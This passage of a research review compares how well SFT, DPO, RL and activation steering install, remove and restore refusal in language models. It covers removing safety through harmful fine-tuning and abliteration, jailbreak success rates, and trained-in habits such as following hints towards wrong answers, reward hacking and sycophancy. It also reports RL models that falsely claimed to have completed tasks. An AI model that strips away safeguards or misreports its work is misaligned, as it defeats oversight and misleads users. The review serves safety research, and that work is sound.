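Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), who are not the team that developed UNDO, provide some evidence for this in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They trained a simple classifier on an original model's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged after harmful SFT. In six models, the probability that a random harmful request scored above a random harmless one was still between 0.75 and 0.995. But the scores had shifted as a group, so the old cut-off between harmful and harmless was at most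 60% accurate in 49 of 72 measurements, where guessing would give 50%.

The surviving signal may have little to do with safety training. Models that had never been safety-trained separated the two kinds of request almost as well as their safety-trained versions (0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.98). Models apparently learn to recognize harm during pretraining, and safety training mostly connects that recognition to refusal. Consistent with this, *No Two Devils Alike* (2024) found that fine-tuning on openly harmful examples disrupts how the harm signal is transmitted in a model's later layers.

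### How similar the models remained inside

Kabir and Tiganj compared the altered models with the originals using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold two models' activations at the same layer on the same prompts, with the averages subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale, and it approaches 0 as they become unrelated. A second measure compared which prompts each model represented as similar to one another.

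By both measures, the RL models stayed closest to the originals and differed mainly in the later layers. The SFT models differed most, at every depth. The abliterated Qwen resembled the RL version, while the abliterated Llama began to diverge from the original at much earlier layers.

That last result is a reason not to treat similarity as a measure of damage, because the abliterated Llama kept nearly all its general ability. It also makes the SFT result harder to interpret, because a model that can no longer do arithmetic or write code will differ from the original in many ways unrelated to refusal.

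### Putting the refusal direction back

The repair test was more specific. For each harmful request, Kabir and Tiganj measured how far the original model's activation extended along its refusal direction v, and gave the altered model's activation h the same extent:

h′ = h + λ(a₀ − a)v.

Here a₀ is the amount along v in the original model and a is the amount in the altered one. Setting λ to 1 restores the original amount exactly. The researchers tried different layers and strengths and reported the best result. In both families the repair worked well after abliteration, partly after RL, and not at all after SFT.

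Kabir and Tiganj conclude that abliteration suppresses one feature, RL leaves the refusal mechanism largely intact, and SFT causes broad changes that are hard to repair. Their design almost guarantees the first conclusion, since the repair puts back what abliteration deletes.

The RL models had kept much of their original extent along v, so a₀ − a was small and the repair added little. Their incomplete recovery shows that the lost extent along v wasn't the main reason they stopped refusing, but it doesn't show how hard RL is to undo by other means.

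The SFT result is more informative, because those models had lost more along v and still did not refuse when v was restored. But this shows only that one kind of repair failed. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reports that refusal returned when a fine-tuned model's entire activation at one layer was replaced with the original model's. In Llama this worked from about the middle of the network onwards, so the later layers could still produce a refusal when they received normal input. Damage from harmful SFT can therefore be reversible, at least when the repair restores the whole activation and not just one direction.

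All these repairs need the original model running alongside the damaged one, so they are useful mainly for diagnosis. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a more practical version that writes the original refusal direction into the weights of a model that lost refusal through specialized fine-tuning.

### Does a reminder about safety work better after RL?

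Kabir and Tiganj's remaining test, which needs no access to the model's internals, added an instruction to consider, before answering, whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse. If RL leaves a model able to recognize harm and SFT does not, the instruction should reduce harmfulness much more in the RL models than in the SFT models. The table gives average harmfulness on the five-point scale.

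| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, RL | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen, SFT | 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama, RL | 5.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Llama, SFT | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The prediction holds very well for Qwen but not at all for Llama. Kabir and Tiganj still say that SFT models in general have negligible sensitivity to the instruction, which is wrong for one of the two they tested.

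Damage from SFT might explain the Llama result. A model that scores 2.4 on school mathematics and 0 on programming may be unable to follow a longer, more complicated prompt, and a confused answer would get a low harmfulness score even though the model hadn't refused. The second compliance test gives this explanation some support. When the SFT Llama complied with a request, its answer was valid 67% of the time, compared with 82% for the RL version.

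In other experiments, models have given harmless responses without refusing. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* applied a classifier for harmful content and a test for refusal phrases to 91,090 responses, and the two disagreed on about a tenth of them. In most of these cases, the classifier rated the response safe although it contained no refusal phrase.

Two results give reason to doubt the explanation. The same damaged Llama scored 4.9 without the added instruction, so it could still produce text the grader considered harmful. Qwen followed instructions about as badly as Llama after SFT, yet its harmfulness score hardly changed. General confusion could explain the difference between the two models only if it depends on something the instruction-following test misses.

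The averages alone aren't enough to settle this. If every response scored either 1 or 5, an average of 2.5 would mean that the SFT Llama complied fully with 37.5% of requests and gave harmless responses to the rest. The same average could come from many muddled answers scoring 2 or 3. Counting refusals and incoherent answers separately would distinguish these cases. Even if confusion fully explains the SFT result, the RL Llama still scored 2.7, so the instruction did not restore its safety as it did Qwen's. The claim therefore has support from only one of the two models, with one training run per method.

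### How quickly safety training restores refusal

If SFT really made refusal hard to repair, it should take a lot of safety training to bring it back. It takes very little. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned several models on harmful examples, including the same two that Kabir and Tiganj used, then trained each on a single example of a refusal. These are the attack success rates:

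| Model | Original | After harmful SFT | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |

The repair took no more than ten passes over that one example. It took no longer when the harmful dataset was a hundred times larger, or when the model had 70 billion weights instead of seven billion. The choice of example did matter. On an older Llama model, training on a general refusal brought the rate to zero, while training on a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%.

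The researchers attribute the speed to the structure of the safety gradient, the change in weights that training on a refusal example favours. In Llama-3.1-8B, 20 directions contained 92% of the gradient's squared size, and different refusal examples pushed the weights in much the same directions. Training on one example can therefore have most of the effect of training on a large set.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that SFT damage resists repair in general. It is compatible with the narrower finding that restoring one activation direction doesn't work, because training on even a single example changes many weights. The models in *Safety at One Shot* also kept their skills through harmful SFT, so they were probably much less damaged than Kabir and Tiganj's Llama.

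Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, used four forms of SFT and two forms of preference optimization to remove models' safety training, then tried to restore it with each of the six methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, most methods restored safety about equally well whether SFT or preference optimization had removed it. DPO was usually the most effective at restoring safety but reduced general ability. When the first stage had hardly made a model less safe, trying to restore safety sometimes made the model more harmful. Repeated rounds of removing and restoring safety reduced general ability and made both steps harder.

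None of these studies compared SFT models with RL or abliterated ones by counting the training updates needed to restore refusal. That count would also depend on how recovery is measured. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Training on secure code corrected its main misalignment score in 35 steps, but some other measures took much longer to recover.

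### Why easy repair does not mean quick loss

If a small change can make a model refuse again, the mechanism for refusal is probably still there, and later training has more ways to reconnect it by accident. This is a reason to expect the removal of refusal to be less durable.

But whether the removal lasts also depends on what later training pushes the model towards. Even if a single refusal example would make a model refuse again, the model could still comply after a long fine-tune that contains no such example. Glass and colleagues' abliterated models regained much of their refusal through SFT and almost none through RL, even though both kinds of training started from the same models, which were therefore equally easy to repair.

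Halloran gave six abliterated models ordinary SFT on harmless instructions. Refusal increased in all six, and the three that weren't reasoning models recovered 40.5–69.8% of their refusal. This agrees with Glass and colleagues' result, but Halloran did not give the same training to the models that had lost refusal through SFT, and those models might have recovered just as much.

Kabir and Tiganj ran a small test that shows how durable the RL result is, though they ran it for another purpose. Their RL models had become so compliant that they claimed to have completed impossible tasks and invented facts about things that don't exist. On one test, Llama invented such facts 97% of the time, up from 16% originally. Fifty more updates that rewarded admitting such limits cut this to 2%. Llama's compliance with harmful requests fell only from 81% to 76%, and Qwen's stayed at 74%. The loss of refusal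 evidently survived a short round of training with a different aim, even though refusal had seemed easy to restore, judging by the models' ratings of harmful requests. Fifty updates is a mild test, and Kabir and Tiganj did not run it on the SFT and abliterated models.

Repair can also make a model safer without bringing refusal back. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) made an abliterated Llama 3 8B safer by training it against classifiers that detect harmful responses from its activations. The repaired model rarely refused, but it tended to reinterpret harmful requests as harmless ones, for instance by treating a question about a weapon as a question about cooking. Counting only refusals would therefore miss most of the improvement. The model also resisted further abliteration, which the researchers attribute to the absence of refusal examples in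 its training.

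## Imitation, preference optimization, reinforcement learning and steering compared

Most developers want to install refusal so that it lasts, or remove an unwanted habit so that it stays away, which is the opposite of what Kabir and Tiganj studied. SFT, DPO and RL can serve either purpose, and run-time steering can also strengthen refusal. The choice between SFT and DPO seems to matter little for making refusal last, but the choice of algorithm can matter a great deal for removing a habit. This is partly because the methods stop changing the model under different conditions.

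### When each method stops pushing

The SFT loss for each token of an example response is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to that token. The model computes its probabilities from scores that it gives to every possible next token. Each update raises the score of the example's token in proportion to 1 − p, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. Suppose a model gives 1% to the wanted answer and 98% to an unwanted one. The update then raises the wanted answer's score in proportion to 0.99 and lowers the unwanted one's in proportion to 0.98. Once the wanted answer has 99%, its score rises in proportion to only 0.01. The updates are therefore largest where the model is most wrong, and they shrink as it learns the example. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls this property self-limiting. SFT doesn't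 train the model to continue from an opening that none of the examples contain.

DPO compares whole responses. If p₀ is the probability that a response had when DPO began, the loss is

−log σ(βm), where m = log[p(preferred)/p₀(preferred)] − log[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)].

The margin m measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred response, and the size of each update is proportional to σ(−βm). With β at 0.1, this factor falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.05 when m reaches 30. By then the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the rejected one has grown by a factor of about ten trillion. But if the rejected response began 10²⁰ times as likely as the preferred one, it is still about ten million times as likely, and DPO has almost stopped. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) explains that the starting point, p₀, comes from a frozen copy of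 the model made when the DPO stage begins. That copy already includes any habit from earlier training.

The usual form of RL in these studies is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the version described earlier that compares each response's reward with its group's average. If every response in a group earns the same reward, every difference from the average is zero, and the reward produces no update. *Too Correct to Learn* (2026) describes this problem in models that get every answer right, but it is just as severe when every answer is wrong. For rewards of 0 or 1, a success rate p and groups of size g, *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the expected variance of the rewards within a group as

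p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g.

The variance in a pass/fail reward is largest when the model succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds. With a success rate of 2% and groups of eight, about 85% of groups contain no success, so their rewards have no variance. Groups without variance are common even in ordinary training. In a standard GRPO run on mathematics problems, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found them in 59% of training steps, and the share grew as training went on.

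Run-time steering has no stopping point of this kind. Later training cannot weaken the steering vector, because the vector isn't in the weights, but it can change the activations the vector acts on.

### DPO and steering on the same data

Guan and colleagues built all their safeguards from the same 5,406 requests, each with one safe and one unsafe response. Two of the three steering methods used these pairs to compute a fixed direction. The third, flow steering, trained a small network to move unsafe activations towards safe ones, so its shift depends on the activation it receives. They later fine-tuned with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary instructions, and did not repeat DPO or recompute the steering afterwards.

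The two fixed directions left the average attack success rate within half a point of the untreated models' rate, so there was no real effect for later training to undo. Flow steering lowered the rate more, but far less than DPO did. Under the second jailbreak, the average rate rose from 1.7% to 14.9% for DPO, from 19.8% to 35.8% for flow steering, and from 28.8% to 39.4% for the untreated models.

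The table gives the advantage of each method over the untreated version of the same model, in percentage points, before and after the fine-tune.

| Model | DPO, first jailbreak | Flow, first jailbreak | DPO, second jailbreak | Flow, second jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 82.0 → 43.9 | 18.1 → 6.9 | 34.6 → 34.9 | 9.3 → 5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6 → 36.4 | 1.3 → 29.4 | 29.7 → 21.1 | 15.3 → 9.9 |
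| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.6 → 9.3 | 11.5 → 3.5 | 16.9 → 17.3 | 2.2 → −4.7 |
| Average | 38.4 → 29.9 | 10.3 → 13.3 | 27.1 → 24.5 | 9.0 → 3.6 |
| Share kept | 78% | 129% | 90% | 40% |

Flow steering's 129% comes entirely from Llama, where it had almost no advantage at first and a large one afterwards. On the two Qwen models, it kept about 35% of its advantage under the first jailbreak, while DPO kept 54%.

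Even the Llama result depends on which layer is steered. Guan and colleagues normally steered Llama at layer 16, and its attack success rate under the first jailbreak fell from 15.3% to 9.9% after the fine-tune. When they steered at layer 8 instead, the rate rose from 7.7% to 71.2%. Without steering, Llama reached only 39.3%, so the layer 8 steering had become harmful once the fine-tune changed the model.

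DPO was the better safeguard in this study, and usually the more durable one, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with it still complied with 87% of harmful requests under the first jailbreak after the fine-tune. The models being compared also didn't have matched behaviour. With only 200 to 500 selected pairs, DPO and flow steering had similar attack success rates on the smallest model (28.8% for DPO with 500 pairs and 27.4% for flow steering with 200). Fine-tuning those two versions would have been a fairer test of durability, but Guan and colleagues didn't do this. They also ran some of the experiments with only one random seed.

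### The case that the algorithm matters little

DPO's good results against steering don't mean that it makes refusal last longer than SFT does. When Guo and colleagues repeated their experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO as the extra safety training, the attack success rate again started at 0%.

| Extra safety training | Before | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
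| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| SFT, 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| SFT, about 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| DPO | 0% | 67.0% | 67.9% |

After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the DPO model scored between the two SFT models, and after 5,000 it nearly matched the better one. None of the three kept much of an advantage over the model with no extra training, and the model trained on 256 SFT examples was about ten points worse than that baseline after the 100-example fine-tune. The comparison isn't well controlled, because the DPO run used a twentieth of the learning rate and two epochs instead of five, but it gives no sign that DPO is inherently much more durable than SFT. The amount of SFT data made a larger difference than the switch from SFT to DPO.

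Guo and colleagues' explanation, a disrupted link between the refusal mechanism and the output, would apply whatever method installed the refusal. To test it, they took the 10,000-example model after its fine-tune and replaced its final-layer activation at the start of the response with the one from before the fine-tune. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying. The swap was almost certain to work, because a model computes its next token directly from its final-layer activation, so the result is limited evidence for the explanation. More informatively, they found that after the fine-tune the signal for refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended up stronger. They did not run either analysis on the DPO model.

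Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training changes little beyond the first few tokens of a response, and their account strongly influenced the view that different kinds of safety training share one weakness. They found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. When they forced the base model, which had no safety training, to begin its responses with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Pretraining had apparently already taught the model how a refusal continues, so safety training had to change little more than the opening words.

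SFT and RL can both produce this shortcut, for different reasons. People who write SFT examples don't naturally write responses that start to help with a crime and then refuse, so the model isn't trained to recover from a bad start. In RL, the model writes its own responses. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it no longer produces the bad starts that would be penalized, so RL has nothing left to correct. If something then gets the model past its opening words, the later tokens of a harmful answer are almost as likely as they were before safety training.

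### How much the wording of refusals matters

If the training examples matter more than the algorithm, changing the examples should change how long refusal lasts. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with SFT on three base models. Each model learned from 9,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones. In one version, the harmful requests came with fixed refusal sentences, and in another, with natural responses that explained what was wrong with each request. The researchers then trained every model on 10,000 more ordinary instructions.

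The researchers also ran a DPO experiment on three different models that already followed instructions. The standard data were ready-made pairs of safe and unsafe responses, and the natural version used pairs they selected from the model's own responses. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses before and after the later training.

| Method and model | Standard safety data | Natural safety data |
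|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 → 74.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
| SFT, Mistral-7B | 23.9 → 86.5 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| SFT, Llama-3-8B | 41.9 → 79.8 | 35.1 → 60.6 |
| DPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.1 → 75.4 | 0.2 → 71.3 |
| DPO, Alpaca-7B | 66.3 → 86.8 | 58.1 → 84.4 |
| DPO, Vicuna-7B | 7.6 → 48.5 | 3.5 → 45.8 |

After SFT, the models with natural responses ended 16 to 19 points lower than those with fixed refusals, but they also started lower, and on Qwen their rate rose more. A variant in which the safe response follows a harmful opening, an idea taken from Qi and colleagues, gives a better comparison. In this variant on Mistral, the rate rose from 15.7% to 85.2% with fixed refusals and from 15.4% to 74.2% with natural responses. The wording therefore made a difference of 11 points between models that started almost equal. The result also counts against the few-tokens account as a complete explanation,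 because training models to recover from a harmful opening hardly helped the fixed refusals, which had ended at 86.5% without it.

With DPO, the natural data lowered the final rate by only two to four points, possibly because the standard DPO data weren't fixed refusals and the contrast was therefore smaller. The SFT and DPO rows can't be compared directly because the starting models differ. The two Mistral models are the closest match. With natural data, they ended at 70.1% after SFT and 71.3% after DPO, although the DPO model had started ten points lower. A near-perfect score after DPO did not guarantee that the behaviour would last.

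Zhang and colleagues suggest that fixed refusals are easy to overwrite because they are unlike the model's ordinary writing. They computed the gradient that each kind of response produced in the final part of Llama-3-8B. The gradient had size 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed sentence and 7.3 for a natural response. This is expected, since the SFT loss produces larger gradients for text that is unlikely under the model. Within each SFT setting, safety tended to deteriorate more when the model's safe responses were less likely under the original model, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67. Across all settings the correlation was only 0.28, so how natural the text is can explain only part of the difference.

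No study here applies SFT and DPO to the same model with the same safety data, stops both at the same level of refusal, and then fine-tunes the resulting models identically. Without that comparison, the main evidence that the algorithm matters little is how much results vary when the algorithm stays the same. Changing the wording or amount of safety data can shift the final rate by 10 to 25 points, and when the model sees the data during training may matter too.

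### Removing a habit that training put there

Preliminary results from an ongoing 2026 project on removing hidden objectives show much larger differences between algorithms. The researchers trained three models, with 3 to 20 billion weights, to choose a wrong answer whenever the prompt pointed to it, for instance through a snippet of grading code or the opinion of a supposed expert. After this training, the models followed such hints almost every time. The researchers then tried to remove the habit with five algorithms, using the same kind of question and the correct answers.

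| Algorithm | Average reduction in hint-following | Range |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83% | 63–95% |
| Self-distillation | 16% | 0–70% |
| RL (GRPO and a related method, PPO) | 13% | 0–98% |
| DPO, eight of nine conditions | 1% | 0–4% |
| DPO, remaining condition | 68% | – |

The effect of RL was nearly all-or-nothing, which its average doesn't show. On one model and one type of hint, GRPO reduced hint-following by 82% and 77% with two random seeds and had no effect with a third. In the runs that failed, every response in every group followed the hint, so all the rewards were equal and GRPO made no update. In SFT, the examples supply the right answer, so the model doesn't have to find it by itself.

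The researchers attribute DPO's failure to margin saturation, as in the example with the ten trillion. The margin grows until DPO almost stops, while the model still strongly prefers the unwanted answer. This can happen, but it doesn't fit all of their results. A smaller β lets the margin grow much further before DPO stalls, so it should have helped. They tried values from 0.01 to 1, with up to ten epochs, and DPO still removed almost nothing. In the runs on the largest model, the reported DPO loss also fell to −7.70. The standard loss cannot go below zero, so it is unclear what those runs were optimizing.

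Another possibility is that DPO changed the models too little. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, deliberately trained demographic biases into models for clinical reasoning and found that DPO left the models closer to the base model than SFT did. Staying close to the base model helps preserve other abilities, but it could make a strong habit harder to displace.

The project also gave the models further harmless training to see whether the habit of following hints returned. Additional SFT reduced hint-following from 47% to 33% in models where the project had used SFT to remove the habit, and from 89% to 36% in models where DPO had mostly failed to remove it. Additional DPO increased it slightly, to 52% and 96% respectively. The researchers conclude that SFT had erased the habit, partly because the models treated with SFT followed hints no more often than models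 that had never learned to do so.

That conclusion goes too far. Lee and colleagues' two students also had almost identical outputs, yet one relearned Korean much faster. The additional SFT was also an easy test, because practice with other multiple-choice questions may discourage following wrong hints. Retraining the cleaned models on examples of the habit would be a harder test.

### SFT and RL with equal starting points

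He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran that harder test in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They too trained models to follow hints towards wrong answers, then removed the habit with several methods, using the same number of prompts and updates for each. Two of the methods train the model to recover from a bad start. Prefix-SFT takes the beginning of a response that follows the hint, adds a correction and a sound answer, and trains the model to imitate the added part. PEARL, the researchers' own method, is GRPO except that some responses must continue from partway through a bad answer the model wrote before treatment, and the reward for these depends only on the continuation.

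The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when the prompt contained a hint. The rate was 70.3% before treatment.

| Method | After removal | After 500 examples of the habit | After 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

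SFT and GRPO showed no difference in durability. They started within a point of each other and stayed within two points throughout. After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, the rate rose to 11.1% for SFT and 12.4% for GRPO. This is one of the cleanest comparisons of SFT and RL available, because the results are averaged over three seeds and the two methods had equal training budgets and nearly matched behaviour.

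It also shows that RL can remove this kind of habit, whereas RL usually failed to do so in the preliminary project. How often the model initially followed the hint may explain part of the disagreement. If each response had a 99% chance of following the hint, all four responses would follow it in about 96% of groups of four, compared with 24% if the chance were 70%.

But the initial rate can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-4B started at 71.9%, about the same as GPT-OSS, and GRPO failed on it, leaving the rate at 74.8%. GRPO also cut the model's accuracy on questions without hints from 46.8% to 25.1%. A model that receives no updates would not lose accuracy, so the failure involved bad updates, not just missing ones. One epoch of SFT before GRPO prevented the failure, and the rate then fell to 1.3%.

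Other comparisons also suggest caution about any fixed ranking. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that algorithms ranked differently by performance in models with three billion and seven billion weights. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested seven ways of training models to behave more consistently. Training made reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) less common in 63% of comparisons, but made sycophancy more common in about 75%.

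### Does RL last longer when the behaviour is broad?

A hint is easy to target because developers can collect prompts that contain one. He and colleagues also studied a behaviour with no such trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, after which it gave harmful or hostile answers to many unrelated questions. They then tried to correct this with 500 general safety examples, and tested whether the correction lasted by training the model on up to 18,000 more examples of insecure code.

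Here the effects of RL appeared to last longer. The share of responses that GPT-4o-mini judged misaligned rose from 3.8% to 14.8% for SFT, but only from 3.2% to 6.3% for GRPO. In this comparison, both GRPO and PEARL followed a short round of SFT. Because GPT-4o-mini had also supplied the rewards for GRPO and PEARL, the researchers had three other models judge the responses.

| Judge | SFT | GRPO | PEARL |
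|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% → 14.8% | 3.2% → 6.3% | 1.0% → 1.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.3% → 13.3% | 1.4% → 6.5% | 0.5% → 0.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.8% → 17.1% | 0.5% → 13.3% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 12.1% → 13.3% | 2.9% → 9.5% | 0.1% → 0.3% |

The researchers used the other judges to check PEARL, and its results hold up very well, but GRPO's apparent durability does not. GRPO ended below SFT according to every judge, but according to the three independent judges it also started well below SFT. The two Qwen judges found that the behaviour increased about as much with GRPO as with SFT, and Nemotron found that it increased more with GRPO. The ratings are also noisy, with Qwen3-235B putting the GRPO model at 12.8% after 500 examples and 4.3% after 2,000. The safer interpretation is that GRPO suppressed the broad behaviour more thoroughly than SFT, but it remains unclear whether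 that suppression was also more durable.

PEARL is better evidence that how a behaviour is removed can affect how long it stays removed. When GRPO and a larger version of PEARL both used 24 responses per prompt, misalignment rose from 0.5% to 1.5% after GRPO and stayed at 0.1% after PEARL, so more training data alone doesn't explain PEARL's advantage. The difference came from where the responses began. Ordinary GRPO rarely trains the model on half-finished bad answers once the model has mostly stopped producing them, a gap Qi and colleagues had identified in RL for safety.

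However, practice with bad starts was not enough by itself. Prefix-SFT offers similar practice through imitation, but it was no more durable than plain SFT against the hint-following examples. After full training on insecure code, more than 12% of its answers were misaligned. The learning objective could explain this, but so could the source of the text. In PEARL the model learns from its own attempts to recover, while in Prefix-SFT it copies a correction someone else wrote. Fraser and colleagues' comparison of human answers with a model's own suggests that the source alone might matter. An SFT run on PEARL's successful recoveries would help separate the two explanations.

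On Qwen3-4B, plain SFT withstood training on 2,000 examples of hint-following better than PEARL did, although the two were level after 500. He and colleagues think SFT did well there because its examples targeted the hint directly. On GPT-OSS, PEARL kept its lead when they lowered the attack's learning rate to a quarter of the original. When they raised it to five times the original, PEARL kept its lead on the broad behaviour but not on hint-following after 2,000 examples, where every method deteriorated badly.

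## When a behaviour is learned and from what data

Developers usually add safety or specialist data only after pretraining, the main training on general text. Several experiments have kept the training method fixed and varied when this data is added or how often each example appears. Many of the resulting models scored about the same at first but differed widely in durability.

### Mixing later data into pretraining

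Feng and colleagues trained models with 135 million and one billion weights in three stages. They first pretrained the models on web text, then trained them on more specialized material, such as text about music, until the models stopped improving. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on an unrelated subject, such as chemistry, and measured how well the models still predicted the specialized material.

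The main experiment varied only λ, the fraction of the music data also mixed into pretraining. At λ = 0, the model was first trained on this data in the second stage. At λ = 1, it had already been trained on all of it once during pretraining, though music still made up only about 3% of the pretraining data. After the second stage, the loss on music was nearly the same at every λ, but after the model was then trained on chemistry, a higher λ consistently gave a lower loss on music.

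However, a model with a higher λ had also seen more music in total. To remove this advantage, the researchers gave every model one pass over the music data, with a fraction λ in pretraining and 1 − λ in the second stage. The models with λ = 0 now scored best on music immediately after the second stage, but those that had seen some of the data during pretraining retained more after the training on chemistry.

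Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes. This makes sense for a developer who wants both a good score at release and good retention. It is less clear for a developer who wants only retention, because Feng and colleagues also report that retention improved consistently as λ rose, which would favour moving all the data into pretraining.

Early exposure helped with all four combinations of subjects tested on the smaller models. On the larger models, it helped with music and with a modern mixture of instruction data, but with FLAN, another instruction dataset, it did not noticeably improve the balance between keeping the old skill and learning the new one. The later training was always SFT, so the results don't cover later DPO or RL.

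Adding dropout or replay to the second stage also helped the smaller models. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and replay here meant mixing in 1% general web text. On the larger models, dropout still improved retention of the music, but replay alone made little difference.

### Why early data might last longer

To explain the result, Feng and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network with separate features, each with an adjustable strength. Some features are useful at the same strength in every stage. Inconsistent features are active in every stage but need a different strength on the specialist data than in the other two stages. Specialized features are active only on the specialist data.

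Without early exposure to specialist text, pretraining provides no signal for learning the specialized features. If a fraction α of the pretraining data is specialist text and a specialized feature has an ideal strength of β, early exposure provides a signal of size αβ. Even a small α can be enough if β is large.

A feature that is missing after pretraining stays missing. As in the two-weight network described earlier, its strength is the product of two weights, and the update to each weight is proportional to the other, so if both are zero, neither changes. The network then has to fit the specialist data by changing the inconsistent features, and later fine-tuning changes them back. But the later data never activates the specialized features, so whatever the network has stored in them remains.

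Suppose an inconsistent feature should have strength 5 for music but 1 for everything else, and a specialized feature should have strength 1.5 for music. If their actual strengths are s and u, the loss on music is

(5 − s)² + (1.5 − u)².

| | Loss on music after music training | Loss on music after later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Without early exposure | 2.25 (s = 5, u = 0) | 18.25 (s = 1, u = 0) |
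| With early exposure | 0 (s = 5, u = 1.5) | 16 (s = 1, u = 1.5) |

The network with early exposure ends up 2.25 ahead, but it had the same lead before the later fine-tuning. In the real experiments, the models were almost level until then. The theory explains why something learned early could survive, but in this simple case it doesn't explain why the advantage didn't show until after fine-tuning. The formal result also guarantees only that early exposure doesn't increase forgetting, and here the loss rises by 16 with or without it.

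The theory also assumes that later training data doesn't affect the specialized features. This may be roughly true when a model is trained on chemistry after music, but an attacker who trains a model on harmful requests would activate the same features that safety training uses.

Feng and colleagues took the SFT version of OLMo-2-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, fine-tuned it on chemistry, and measured how much it forgot of 50,000 examples from its SFT data. It forgot less of the familiar examples, meaning those the base model already predicted well. Among examples with equal loss after SFT, it forgot the familiar ones only about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones. This is a correlation, since nobody controlled what the base model had seen, but it agrees with the finding that refusals in natural wording outlast those in stock phrases.

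### The last stretch of pretraining

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested whether the last text a model trains on before SFT affects how long refusal lasts. They made six copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that had trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source. Two sources were ordinary web text with different filters, and the others were mathematics, synthetic educational text, writing about norms and the conduct of AI systems, and safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers.

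All six copies then received the same SFT, which included refusal examples, followed by the same DPO for general helpfulness. After SFT, the copy with ordinary web text refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the copy with safety text refused 88.2%. The two also scored within about a point of each other on general ability and following instructions. DPO then reduced refusal by 32.2 points in the web copy, to about 57%, and by 24.0 points in the safety copy, to about 64%. Refusal was therefore more durable in the safety copy, whether durability means the final rate or the size of the fall.

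The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced DPO with RL on arithmetic tasks and when they repeated the DPO experiment on Pythia-1B, an older open model. The table gives the loss of refusal in percentage points.

| Model and later training | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, DPO | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| OLMo, RL on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| OLMo, RL on number puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |
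| Pythia, DPO | 25.3 | 10.5 |

Both OLMo copies learned the arithmetic equally well, so the safety copy didn't keep its refusal by learning less.

The difference is largest on Pythia, but after SFT the web copy refused more harmful requests than the safety copy (84.3% compared with 79.6%), so Lu and colleagues treat the result only as supporting evidence. The safety copy's lower starting rate can't explain why it ended with the higher rate, at 69.1% compared with 59.0%. But it could exaggerate the difference in how far the two rates fell, if the safety copy had never learned some of the refusals that DPO removed most easily.

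The order of the text mattered as well as its content. Two more OLMo copies were trained on the same safety text and web text, but in opposite orders. Averaged over three benchmarks, DPO reduced refusal by 20.9 points when the safety text came last and by 35.9 points when it came first.

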